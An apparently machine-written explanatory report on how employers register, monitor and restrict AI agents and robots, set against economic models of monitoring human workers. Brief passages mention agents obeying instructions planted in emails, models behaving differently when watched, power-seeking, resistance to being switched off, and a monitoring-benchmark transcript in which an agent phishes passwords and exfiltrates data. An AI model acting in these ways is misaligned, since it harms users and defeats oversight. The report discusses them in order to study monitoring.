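# How employers monitor and restrict robots and AI agents, compared with the monitoring of human workers

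## Why employers monitor workers, human and artificial

Workplace monitoring means collecting and reviewing information about how work gets done. People tend to call it surveillance when it is continuous or extends beyond the task. Employers monitored workers long before computers. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) describes two older systems of control. The assembly line set the pace and kept workers in their places, while the office bureaucracy relied on job descriptions, rules and supervisors' judgment. Software now does much of what both systems did. Its use to direct, evaluate or discipline workers, as human managers once did, is called algorithmic management. *Algorithmic Management*, a scholarly overview of the field, traces the research back to a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers by Lee and colleagues.

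Employers have since begun giving work to machines that also need monitoring. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks using tools such as email, databases or code, with little step-by-step direction. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves around or handles objects in them. Either one is an artificial worker when it does work that an employer would otherwise give to a person, whatever its legal or moral status. The employer is the organisation that uses the machine. The vendor is the company that makes or hosts it, and may receive data from it. The owner is the named person in the employer's organisation who is accountable for a particular agent or robot, regardless of who holds legal title to it.

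### One task and one shift

The worked examples in this report use a fictional distributor of medical and office supplies. It has 200 AI agents, which together complete 50,000 tasks a day, and 40 mobile robots in its warehouse. These numbers are also invented.

At 9.12 one morning a dental clinic emails to complain that two of its twelve boxes of gloves arrived crushed. The mail system passes the message to a customer service agent. The agent looks up the order, opens the clinic's photograph, retrieves the returns policy and calculates a credit of £46. Agents at this firm may issue credits of up to £40 without approval, so it sends a request to a supervisor and waits. She approves it at 9.31. The agent issues the credit, writes to the clinic and closes the ticket.

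Nearly all of this can leave a record. A trace is the ordered record of one agent task. It contains the instructions, the tool calls (requests that the agent sends to other programs), their results and any approvals. This trace includes the clinic's address and photograph, and shows that the supervisor took nineteen minutes, or slightly less, to answer.

One of the robots starts at six, on its charger. It tests its brakes and laser scanner, then the software that runs the fleet assigns its first job, carrying a shelf to packing station 7. All day it transmits telemetry, which is automatic reports of its position, speed, load, battery level and the cause of every stop. At 10.40 a warehouse worker steps out from between two racks, and the robot's scanner detects her and it brakes. In the afternoon its wheels slip on a spill and someone pushes it clear by hand. The log records both incidents,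 and the entry for the first also shows where the worker was standing at 10.40.

### What the employer cannot see

Monitoring is worth considering because of what economists call the principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) has another (the agent) act on its behalf, and the agent knows and does things that the principal cannot observe. An agent in this older sense is anyone who acts for someone else, software or not. An employer that sees only results cannot easily tell poor work from bad luck, or good work from work that only looks good.

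Kellogg and colleagues retell a case from a telecommunications company that gave its sales staff software recommendations about which customers to approach. The staff, who earned commission, could not see the basis for the recommendations and often thought they were wrong, so they only pretended to follow them. The company eventually fired many of them. An AI agent's records can also differ from the work actually done. A ticket marked "resolved" shows only that the agent closed it, and a clinic may still be short of two boxes of gloves.

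The causes differ, though. Most accounts of the problem start from conflicting interests, since the employer wants effort and the worker finds effort burdensome. Software has no free time to protect, but its work can still diverge from what the employer wanted. The instructions may be incomplete, or the agent may treat text in an incoming email as an order. The vendor also trained the model for thousands of customers, not specifically for this distributor. The employer's difficulty in knowing what the worker is doing therefore largely applies to machines too, whether or not the conflict of motives does.

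A complete record doesn't solve the problem either, because someone has to read it. If a person spent one minute on each trace, the distributor's 50,000 tasks a day would take 833 hours to review, or a full day's work for 104 people. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, already has a similar problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents.

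### Security, safety, quality and pace

Employers monitor for at least four purposes, and data that serves one of them may be useless for another.

| Purpose | What the employer wants to know | Data from an agent | Data from a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Has anyone reached data or places that should be out of bounds? | Logins, files opened, addresses contacted | Remote commands, network connections, areas entered |
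| Safety | Could someone get hurt? | Changes to orders for medical goods, actions that nobody can undo | Speed, distance from people, emergency stops |
| Quality | Is the work right? | A sample of finished tasks, checked against the correct answer | Shelves taken to the wrong station, damaged stock |
| Pace | How much work gets done, how fast and at what cost? | Start and finish times, time spent waiting, computing charges | Jobs per hour, idle time, time on the charger |

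A security team could do its job knowing only which addresses an agent wrote to, while someone checking quality needs to read the letters, though perhaps only two hundred of them. The distinction matters because employers rarely use data only for the purpose that justified collecting it. Kellogg and colleagues describe trucking companies' systems that record speed, braking and lane departures, which affect safety, along with idling time and fuel efficiency, which affect cost. The delivery company UPS calculated that saving one minute per driver per day could be worth almost $15 million, and a firm that knows this will find it hard to use location data only for looking into accidents.

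Much of the data on how fast agents work reflects how fast people respond to them. Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, a Business Today article that reported on the company's study of its own workforce. An employer that timed such agents to speed them up would mostly be timing the staff who answer them.

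### The six functions of algorithmic management

Kellogg and colleagues build on Edwards's 1979 scheme, which divides managerial control into direction, evaluation and discipline. Reviewing the research on algorithms at work, they found that employers use software to direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. They call these six methods "mechanisms", though other writers call them "functions". The scheme describes the management of people, and some parts fit machines better than others.

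Restricting means letting workers see only certain information and do only certain things. Uber did not show drivers a passenger's destination until they had accepted the ride. The distributor can restrict its customer service agent with an allowlist, which lets the agent write to approved contacts, such as the clinic, and blocks all others. Recommending means steering workers toward a choice without forcing it. When three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe, Uber prompted the driver to go home. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a line in its written instructions, such as "offer a replacement before a refund".

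People who manage agents need to distinguish instructions from technical limits, because both can look like rules. An agent may depart from an instruction in its prompt, but it can't send a message through a mail server that refuses the address.

A restriction on a machine can also affect the people who work with it. Kellogg and colleagues cite a hospital that used software to limit, moment by moment, the requests pharmacy assistants could make to load their robots with stock. Patients waiting for prescriptions benefited, but the assistants' work became more intense.

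Recording has the most obvious counterpart among artificial workers. In one warehouse business, handheld scanners registered when workers were late or searched a bin that did not hold the item, and a persistently low score alerted a manager. Traces and telemetry similarly record what artificial workers do. Rating turns these records, or customers' opinions, into a measure of performance. One company gave each contractor a "kharma" score that combined the views of managers, colleagues and clients with a record of budgets and deadlines met, and contractors with high scores had better access to new projects. The distributor might score its agents on a weekly sample of closed tickets. That score reflects a model version and its instructions more than an individual agent, and it goes out of date when either changes.

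Replacing human workers can mean cutting off their access to work without any manager making a decision. Ride-hailing platforms deactivated drivers whose ratings or acceptance rates fell too low. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, closed the accounts of people who kept bidding for projects and never won one. An employer can also remove an agent by switching it off or going back to an earlier version. But replacement disciplines human workers largely because those who keep their jobs know that others are ready to take them. Withdrawing one agent gives the distributor no good reason to expect its other 199 to take more care.

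Employers can reward human workers, but rewards don't apply to AI agents in the same way. Platforms offer compliant workers more work, better pay or more flexible hours. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a market for small online tasks, most jobs paid about one or two dollars an hour and a few paid ten to twenty, so some workers passed up modest, certain earnings for a chance at the better-paid jobs. One sales department turned its work into a basketball game, with warm leads as layups and cold calls as jump shots. The distributor could send more tickets to its best-scoring agent, but that would be scheduling rather than a reward, because the agent has no money to spend and no preference about shifts.

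Engineers use the word "reward" in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that uses a numerical score to adjust a model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The vendor usually does this before the employer receives the product. Training changes the model itself, whereas a bonus gives a worker a reason to act without changing her. An employer that trains its own models comes closer to rewarding them, though "retooling" might be the more accurate word.

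### How far the practice has spread

Large companies have taken up agents faster than smaller ones. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 participants. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as "scaling", so the figures don't show how many agents a firm runs.

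The figures for individual business functions are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which covers the same survey, gives 12% of all respondents for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing. These figures are for software. McKinsey's definition covers systems that are based on foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) and that plan and carry out several steps by themselves, so it excludes a warehouse robot that follows a fixed program.

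Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports, from Anthropic's own disclosure, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before it goes ahead. A second system reviews the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the second system is meant to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

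Anthropic's AI agents began working more hours than its human staff in March 2026, according to Business Today. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were by themselves working six hours for every human hour, Wilmers and colleagues found. Agents had already been working for longer without interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest-running sessions of its coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Anthropic builds and sells agents, so its experience is no guide to the average distributor, but it gives an early view of what supervision involves at that volume. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

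The use of software to manage people long ago spread beyond the gig economy, where researchers first studied it. The cases Kellogg and colleagues had gathered by 2020 already included hospitals, newsrooms, a health consultancy and a bank.

### Where artificial workers differ

Employers pay artificial workers no wage that they could raise or dock, but they do pay to run them. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had constrained their use of AI. These costs include charges for tokens, the small units of text vendors use to meter their models. An agent's pace therefore matters largely because of the expense. An agent may repeat a failed search for hours, whereas a person would give up and ask a colleague.

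Employers can also copy an agent, unlike a human clerk. If all 200 of the distributor's agents run on one model with the same instructions, a flaw that spoils one task in a thousand will spoil 50 a day, all in the same way. However, a fault found in one agent is probably present in the others, so a single correction may fix the problem in all of them.

Firms can often replay an agent's decision by giving it the same email and order data, changing one detail and comparing the results. They cannot send the supervisor back to 9.12 to see what she would have done with a clearer photograph. The repetition is seldom perfect, because a model may produce different text from identical input, vendors update their models, and the order database has changed since. Replay is harder for robots, because the log will reproduce the route but not the spill or the woman between the racks.

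The last difference is that companies other than the employer may also receive data from an artificial worker. A human employee normally reports to one employer, though agency staff are a partial exception. An agent that runs on a vendor's computers sends the vendor the text it works on, and a robot may transmit telemetry to its manufacturer throughout the shift. The contract and the settings determine how much the vendor keeps and for how long. The clinic's complaint, its photograph and the supervisor's approval may therefore reach a company the clinic has never heard of.

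## Deciding how much monitoring is worth its cost

The distributor could check all of its agents' 50,000 daily tasks, a few of them or none. Checking can justify its cost in two ways, through deterrence and interception. Deterrence leads workers to behave better because they fear detection, even in work that nobody inspects. Interception catches a fault in time to prevent or repair the harm, so it works only on tasks that a person or program has checked. Employers of people can count on some of both, but employers of AI agents have to rely mainly on interception, which usually means checking a larger share of the work if each check costs little.

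### Detection and wages

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, use a model of deterrence to explain why wages don't fall until everybody has a job. If they did, a worker sacked for shirking could walk into an identical job the same day. She would lose nothing by being dismissed, so she might as well shirk. Employers therefore pay above the going rate to give workers something to lose. When all of them do this, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment means a sacked worker can't count on finding another job right away.

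In the model a worker puts in either a fixed amount of effort or none, and the employer can't tell which from her output. She will put in the effort if

w ≥ rV + (r + b + q)e/q

where

- w is the wage;
- e is what the effort costs her, in the same units as the wage;
- V is the value to her, over the rest of her life, of being unemployed, including her chances of finding work again;
- r is the rate at which she discounts the future, so that rV is V expressed as a steady income;
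- b is the rate at which jobs end for reasons unrelated to her conduct, such as relocation;
- q is the detection rate, the probability per unit of time that the employer catches her if she shirks.

The condition comes from comparing a diligent worker with a shirker in the same job. The diligent worker gets w − e and leaves at rate b. The shirker gets all of w but leaves at rate b + q, because the employer fires any shirker it catches. The inequality follows from requiring the job to be worth at least as much to the diligent worker as to the shirker. Shapiro and Stiglitz also write it as q(S − V) ≥ e, where S (a simpler label than theirs) is the value of the job to a shirker. The detection rate, multiplied by what the shirker would lose through dismissal, must be at least as large as the effort she saves.

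The last term can be split into e + (r + b)e/q. Only the second part contains q, and it shrinks as q grows, so closer monitoring lowers the wage needed to secure effort. In an invented example with annual figures, effort costs the worker $10,000, rV is $20,000, r is 0.05 and b is 0.15. If the employer takes two years on average to catch a shirker, q is 0.5 and the lowest wage that secures effort is $34,000. If it takes six months, q is 2 and that wage falls to $31,000. The closer monitoring is therefore worth up to $3,000 per worker per year, assuming that conditions elsewhere in the labour market, and so V, stay the same.

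An employer can therefore choose between monitoring workers more closely and paying them more. Shapiro and Stiglitz did not think competition would lead employers to the right balance. When output rises in proportion to employment in their model, employers monitor too much from society's point of view, and a tax on monitoring would raise welfare.

### Who responds to an audit

The model assumes that everybody shirks whenever they gain from it. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) called such employees "rational cheaters" and studied a call centre company to see how many there were. The staff asked people for donations and earned more when they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to make some up. The company could catch them by ringing back some of the supposed donors. In an experiment, the researchers varied the rate of monitoring while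 employees did their ordinary jobs, and observed the effect on false reports.

A significant fraction of the employees cheated more when monitoring fell, as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond at all. Those who cheated more were mainly employees who thought the company generally treated them badly.

This complicates the wage calculation, because extra audits don't change the behavior of workers who would have reported honestly anyway. The return on monitoring therefore depends on how many of the staff would cheat if they saw an opportunity. The employer's own conduct seems to affect that number, so treating people decently may partly substitute for audits. However, the experiment covered only one kind of cheating in one line of business, so other employers can't use it to determine how many of their own staff would cheat.

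### Why the threat has little hold on an agent

Almost none of the variables in the condition apply to the distributor's customer service agent, which has no wage to lose and no effort to save. Raising q therefore doesn't change its reasons for doing the job properly.

Kolt (2025) makes this argument more generally in *Governing AI Agents*. Bonuses, fines and dismissal work by appealing to a person's self-interest, but AI agents don't by default value money or freedom. AI agents also often fail because they lack competence. Kolt gives the example of a customer service agent that gives out wrong information about company policy in an unfamiliar situation. A threat would not prevent that mistake, even in a human worker, because the worker still wouldn't know the answer.

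Kolt thinks that building agents that care about penalties might backfire. An agent with its own financial interests would have a reason to put them ahead of its employer's, which is the conflict that incentive schemes for people are meant to manage. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Monitoring might sometimes change an agent's conduct, since Kolt cites research that found power-seeking tendencies in some AI systems, and models may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. But a firm has no good basis for estimating that effect when it budgets for monitoring.

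### Fifty thousand tasks at five cents a check

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the distributor's agent tasks goes wrong, such as when an agent changes a standing order for the wrong clinic, and that each failure costs the firm $2,000. At 50,000 tasks a day, the firm can expect five failures and a loss of $10,000 daily. An automated check costs $0.05 per task and catches four out of five failures early enough to avoid the loss.

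Checking everything costs $2,500 a day and saves $8,000. Checking a random 5% costs $125 and saves $400, leaving $9,600 in daily losses, because the sample contains only a twentieth of the failures.

The same sample could do far more with people. Where carelessness is a choice, inspecting a little of their work can improve the rest, whereas an agent's unchecked tasks go wrong exactly as often as before. Suppose a clerk saves $2 worth of effort whenever she skips a step. If being caught would cost her $1,000 in lost earnings, inspecting 5% of her work gives each skipped step an expected penalty of $50, so she has good reason to do all of it properly. Some clerks, like the unresponsive staff at the call centres, would have done so without any inspection, and no sample deters an honest mistake.

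A check breaks even when its cost equals the average loss it prevents, which is the chance of a failure, times the share of failures the check averts, times the loss per failure (L). If a check costs $0.05, then 0.0001 × 0.8 × L = $0.05, so L = $625. Checking is worth its cost when the average failure costs more than that.

The result of this calculation doesn't depend on the sampling rate, because costs and savings rise in proportion to the number of tasks checked. On these assumptions, if checking one randomly chosen task saves more than it costs, the firm should check every task, and otherwise it should check none. The firm can do better than checking everything if it knows where losses are likely to occur. Suppose that the riskiest tenth of tasks, such as those that change medical orders or move money, accounts for 90% of the losses.

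| Tasks checked each day | Cost | Loss averted | Loss remaining | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Random 5% | $125 | $400 | $9,600 | $275 |
| Riskiest 10% | $250 | $7,200 | $2,800 | $6,950 |
| All | $2,500 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $5,500 |

Checking the other 45,000 tasks would cost $2,250 and save only $800. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, recommend this kind of tiering, and complain that firms currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. But tiering requires the firm to know beforehand which tasks are risky. If a category the firm considered low-risk turns out to contain an expensive failure, no one will have been checking it.

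Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network security, where engineers came to log perhaps one in every 1,000 packets of data. Sampling works there when an intrusion produces thousands of packets, since a few will probably land in the sample. It could also work for the distributor when a fault is common. If a bad update to the agents' instructions spoiled 2,000 tasks in a morning, a 5% sample would contain about 100 of them. But the sample would probably miss an isolated, expensive failure. Similarly, a warehouse robot's laser scanner has to run for the whole shift, because it must be on whenever somebody steps out from between the racks.

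### Whether a sanction can land on someone else

The agent may be indifferent to punishment, but the people and companies behind it are not. The vendor wants to keep its customers. Kolt cites an argument by the legal scholars Jacob and Shapira that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage. The distributor could collect evidence of failures from its 5% sample, then demand a better product or switch vendors.

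This is a reasonable point, but the threat works slowly, and one distributor may be a small part of a vendor's revenue. Compensation can discourage monitoring. If the contract made the vendor refund 70% of each loss, a $2,000 failure would cost the distributor only $600. That is below the $625 break-even point, so the distributor would save money by switching off its checks, even though the refund would not help the clinic that received the wrong goods.

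Sanctions affect the agent's owner more than the agent because she has a wage and a job to lose, so the reasoning of Shapiro and Stiglitz applies to her directly. Randomly auditing whether she tested a change to the agent's instructions, or removed access it no longer needed, could make her more careful about every change. But audits can reduce only the failures that more care would have prevented. If she is punished for a one-in-10,000 error that no reasonable test would have revealed, she is being punished for bad luck rather than carelessness.

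Retraining is the strongest objection to the case against sampling. When the firm finds a failure, it can rewrite the instructions, or the vendor can retrain the model, and all 200 agents may improve at once. Because this improvement comes from correcting the agents rather than deterring them, a check can be worth more than the single loss it averts, even if the agents don't respond to being watched.

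The value of sampling depends on how much the resulting repairs reduce failures. If repairs based on a 5% sample halved the failure rate, daily losses would fall to $5,000, and the checks would avert another $200 of them. Adding the $125 cost of checking would bring the firm's total to $4,925 a day, close to the $4,500 it would bear if it checked every task but learned nothing from the results. If repairs brought failures below one in 32,000 tasks, checking every task at five cents each would cost more than it saved.

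But checking only a sample finds rare failures slowly. A 5% sample includes a failure every four days on average, and the check detects four in five of those, so the firm waits about five days to find its first. By then about 25 tasks have gone wrong, at a cost of $50,000. Checking every task finds four failures a day. A sensible firm might therefore check everything when it introduces an agent or a new model version, and cut back once the failure rate has dropped.

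### A fault found too late

Whether a check averts the assumed 80% of losses depends on when it happens. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built a set of about 6,200 agent transcripts to test monitors on timing as well as accuracy. They gave a monitor credit only if its first warning fell within the "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal.

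In one transcript from Pramod and colleagues, the agent commits at message 25 to sending an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords. It collects the passwords, logs in, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A warning at message 71 would be accurate but almost useless, since nobody can recall the data. The window between commitment and harm lasted a median of 10 messages when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and two when the harmful instruction arrived inside a document or another tool's output. Every monitor the researchers tried was poor at placing its warning within the window for the split requests, even though the better ones could tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones quite reliably.

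Companies do use slower monitors. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion, and the company says shorter delays could eventually let it check actions before they happen. Half an hour is often soon enough to repair a mistake. The distributor could reverse a mistaken credit or stop a parcel that was still in the warehouse, though it couldn't retrieve a clinic's photograph from the wrong recipient's inbox. Srikumar and Nguyen say an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

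If a delayed check averted only 30% of the distributor's losses, checking everything would save $3,000 a day at the same cost of $2,500, and the break-even loss would rise from $625 to about $1,670. The delay would remove most of the net savings from checking. It makes sense to pay for checks before irreversible actions and to check the other actions later.

### What automated screening and storage cost

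Anthropic found that its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's output in real time for violations of written rules, at first added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company has since cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more demanding analysis only on the small share that the check flags. If the distributor's agents cost $0.20 a task to run, or $10,000 a day, the bill for such screening would have fallen from $2,300 to $100 a day. But these classifiers screen for prohibited content, and would probably not detect that an agent had credited a clinic for the wrong gloves.

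Another model may have to read the trace for that. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) puts the cost of 96 language model calls, each of about 2,000 tokens, at roughly $0.50. The paper is about supervising long computing jobs, not misconduct, but its figure gives a rough price for such reading. At that rate, five cents buys about 19,000 tokens, or roughly 14,000 words, which is ample for one complaint about gloves.

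The cost climbs when the monitor has to keep up with the agent. Take a trace of 20 messages, half of them the agent's, with 200 tokens in each. These are the costs of three ways of reading it at the same rate, leaving out the monitor's own instructions and answers:

- Reading only the agent's messages, one at a time, takes 2,000 tokens. That is half a cent a task, or $260 a day for the distributor.
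- Reading the whole trace once, at the end, takes 4,000 tokens and costs $520 a day.
- Rereading the whole conversation after every new message takes 42,000 tokens. That is eleven cents a task, or nearly $5,500 a day.

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors that work in the first and last of these ways. Rereading can help the monitor detect when several individually harmless requests add up to a harmful one, but it costs eleven cents a task, which raises the distributor's break-even loss to about $1,370. Discounts for text the model has already processed would lower this figure, while averaging several scores for each message, as Pramod and colleagues did, would raise it. None of these figures includes the pay of the people who investigate false alarms.

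Firms that run their own models can monitor them much more cheaply. One method is a probe, a small statistical test applied to the numbers inside a model while it works, which doesn't need a second model to read the text. *MCAIR* (2026) reports a scoring time of under 0.2 milliseconds per model call. If each of the distributor's tasks took ten calls, scoring them all would use less than two minutes of processor time a day. That excludes the time needed to extract the numbers from the model and to make any correction after a warning. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that reuses the agent's own model in a similar way and needs almost no extra memory. An employer that rents its model from a vendor usually can't see inside it and would depend on the vendor to offer such a test.

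Some checks need no AI. *Deep Researcher Agent* cut its monitoring bill to zero by having ordinary software check every 15 minutes that a job was still running and read the last 50 lines of its log. The distributor could likewise use a simple rule to block any credit larger than the order it relates to.

The cost of storage is harder to estimate. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that it would be impractically expensive for a bank to store and process a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool call, but they give no figure. The text alone can take up little space. At about four bytes a token, the 4,000-token traces above would fill 0.8 gigabytes a day, or around 290 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. If the log saved the full input to the model at every message, it would store the early messages repeatedly and grow to about three terabytes a year. Photographs and robot video would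 take up far more space, and processing the records to make them searchable may well cost more than the disks.

Finally, there is the cost of setting a monitor up. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) gives a payback formula for probes that stop an agent early when its task is heading for failure. The number of tasks needed to break even is

N = C / (sT − M)

where C is the one-time cost of collecting examples and fitting the probes, T is the average cost of running a task, s is the share of that cost which early stopping saves, and M is the cost of monitoring one task. If set-up cost the distributor $3,000, tasks cost $0.20, early stopping saved a tenth of that and monitoring cost half a cent, the probes would pay for themselves after 200,000 tasks, or four days. If monitoring cost two cents or more, they never would. The formula counts only savings in computing, so a probe that also prevented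 a $2,000 failure would pay back sooner.

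## Registering each agent and robot and naming who answers for it

The distributor has to know that an agent exists before it can check the agent's work. A personnel department hears about a new clerk because she needs a contract and a salary. An agent needs neither, and an employee can install one on a laptop in an afternoon without telling anybody. Employers can keep track with a register that lists each agent and robot with its purpose, access and owner.

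### Finding what is already running

A first inventory can draw on records the firm already keeps. Invoices from AI vendors show which departments are paying for a model, and sign-in logs show which accounts are active at three in the morning. Suppose the distributor's IT department knows of 187 agents. The invoices lead it to nine more that the marketing and purchasing teams set up on their own, and a scan of company laptops finds another four, for a total of 200. Robots are harder to overlook, but a walk round the warehouse finds only 40 of the 42 listed in the fleet software, because two went back to the manufacturer in the spring.

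The four agents on the laptops are the hardest to find. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can download an agent and run it on their own hardware, which bypasses the company that would otherwise see its inputs and outputs. If the model also runs on the laptop, the employer has no vendor invoice to trace it by either.

Microsoft (2026) put Agent 365, a product for registering and controlling agents, on general sale on 1 May, and released with it a preview of a tool that looks for agents staff have installed themselves. The tool first covered OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, and Microsoft planned to add others such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Customers in an early-access programme can see which devices are running OpenClaw and block the common ways of running it. Microsoft promised a preview in June of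 a map showing each agent's device, the identities associated with it and the cloud resources those identities can reach.

The search covers Windows devices, so a firm whose designers use Macs would have to check those separately. An empty list means only that the tool recognised no agent on the computers it could inspect.

Agent 365 can import lists of cloud-based agents from Amazon's and Google's platforms. That feature was also in preview in May, and Microsoft (2026) said in a roadmap entry that it planned a general release for July.

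Microsoft sells a tool for finding unregistered agents, so it has an interest in telling customers that they are widespread. In its announcement, Microsoft says these agents multiply fast but gives no count of them and cites no independent test of how many its tool finds. The product costs $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, however many agents there are. The distributor would pay $375 a month if 25 of its people did so. A firm with a dozen agents could use a spreadsheet instead, as long as somebody kept it up to date.

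### Giving each one its own identity

An identifier distinguishes one agent or robot from another. A credential, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a radio tag, lets it prove which one it is. The "R-27" painted on a robot's side is an identifier, which anyone could copy. The key stored in the robot's computer is a credential, which the warehouse network checks before accepting a connection. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal agents' IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users, so an identifier alone should never grant access.

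What counts as one agent is less obvious. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) starts from aircraft IDs, which identify a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. It proposes attaching IDs to instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. If each task at the distributor is a separate instance, the firm needs 50,000 new IDs a day.

It can do this with two levels of identification. The register holds 200 standing entries, one for each agent, and every trace carries the agent's number followed by a run number. Each agent averages 250 runs a day, and the run number distinguishes the complaint about crushed gloves from the next one in the queue. The agent's owner, purpose and access are recorded only in its register entry, which somebody can realistically keep correct.

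Agents can also start other agents to do parts of a job. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had done this. This matters because stopping the first agent may leave the others running. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says an ID could tie these sub-agents' activities to the original agent. The distributor could enforce the link by refusing a sign-in from any sub-agent that lacks its parent's run number.

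Chan and colleagues describe three choices in designing an agent identifier: which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent took part. These choices can differ within one task. When the customer service agent issues a credit, the accounts system should receive the agent's exact number, which can travel in a header (a short label attached to a request between programs). The clinic may need to know only that software wrote the letter. For pictures, the identifier would be a watermark, which a determined user may easily remove.

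The number also doesn't identify the agent outside the firm. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The clinic's purchasing software would need a global identifier to check that an offer of replacement gloves came from the distributor. The distributor's sign-in service could match that identifier to the local number and confirm that the agent exists.

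Microsoft issues such identities through Entra, its sign-in service, under the name Entra Agent ID. Agent 365 covers both agents that use a person's access, such as one that sorts her inbox, and agents that have their own, such as one that sorts support tickets. When an agent uses a person's access, the log should name both of them, because otherwise an email the agent sent would look as if the person had sent it.

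### A complete entry for an agent and for a robot

Chan and colleagues call the information attached to an identifier an "agent card". It can cover the underlying system, including test results and past incidents; the particular agent, including its tools, permissions and goals; and the people and companies involved. The two entries below follow that outline, with additions for robots and retirement. The names and details are invented.

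| Field | Agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Number | CS-014 | R-27 |
| Identity | Its own account in the sign-in system; a new run number for each task | Manufacturer's serial number on the chassis; network key; door tag |
| Purpose | Answers complaints about orders and issues credits | Carries shelves between the racks and packing stations 1 to 12 |
| Outside its job | Standing orders for medical goods | The cold store and the loading bay |
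| Vendor and version | Rented model, version of 3 August 2026; instructions, version 22 | Robot maker's software, release 5.2; warehouse map of 14 September 2026 |
| Owner | Ruth Callan, customer service manager | Owen Pryce, warehouse manager |
| Deputy | Moira Tait, returns supervisor | Len Foss, night shift lead |
| Access | Reads orders, customers' photographs and the returns policy; writes to approved contacts; credits up to £40 | Aisles A to M; doors 3 and 4, from 6.00 to 22.00 |
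| Who approves exceptions | Supervisor on duty, for credits above £40 | Shift lead, for any trip outside the mapped aisles |
| May start other agents | No | Not applicable |
| Data that leaves the firm | Emails and photographs, to the model vendor, which keeps them for 30 days | Position, speed, load, battery level and faults, to the manufacturer |
| Past incidents | Credited the wrong branch of a clinic, 19 May 2026 | Wheels slipped on a spill, 22 September 2026 |
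| How to stop it | Disable the account; open tickets go to staff | Red button on the body, or the stop command in the fleet software |
| In service since | 2 March 2026 | 11 November 2024 |
| Last review | 3 August 2026, new model version | 14 September 2026, new map |
| Next review | 3 February 2027, or sooner if the job changes | 14 March 2027, or sooner if the job changes |
| On retirement | Close the account, cancel its keys to the order and mail systems, keep this entry | Cancel the network key and door tag, erase the map, end the manufacturer's remote access, keep this entry |

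The owner needs the authority to switch the agent off without asking anyone, and enough time to know what it does. If 25 people own the distributor's 200 agents, each has eight, which seems manageable alongside another job. One IT manager who owned all 200 would not have time to know what each one does.

A staff record has some of the same fields, such as job title, manager and start date, but its sections on pay, sickness and discipline aren't needed here. The register still contains information about people. Chan and colleagues warn that agent cards may identify users, and that when agents stand in for people, information about the agent might amount to information about the person. If a clerk has her own agent, anyone who can see how many times it ran on a given day could roughly estimate how busy she was. The distributor could let all staff look up an agent's purpose and owner, but restrict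 its usage figures to those who need them.

### Robots and doors

A robot's serial number identifies its hardware but isn't always enough to track the robot through repairs. If a technician replaces R-27's computer, the chassis keeps its serial number but the network key changes, and the fleet software may treat it as a new machine. The register therefore needs to link both the serial number and the network key to the firm's own number for the robot.

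Fleet software also shows where each machine is. ANYbotics, a Zurich company, makes four-legged robots that inspect industrial plants. Moneycab's *ANYbotics beginnt Auslieferung von ANYmal X*, which presents ANYbotics' account of its newest model, describes operators who run their whole fleet from one place, plan its rounds and follow each robot's status, battery level and position by live video. The distributor could compare such positions with its register once a day. If a robot reports from an aisle not listed in its entry, it has either strayed or been given a new job that nobody recorded.

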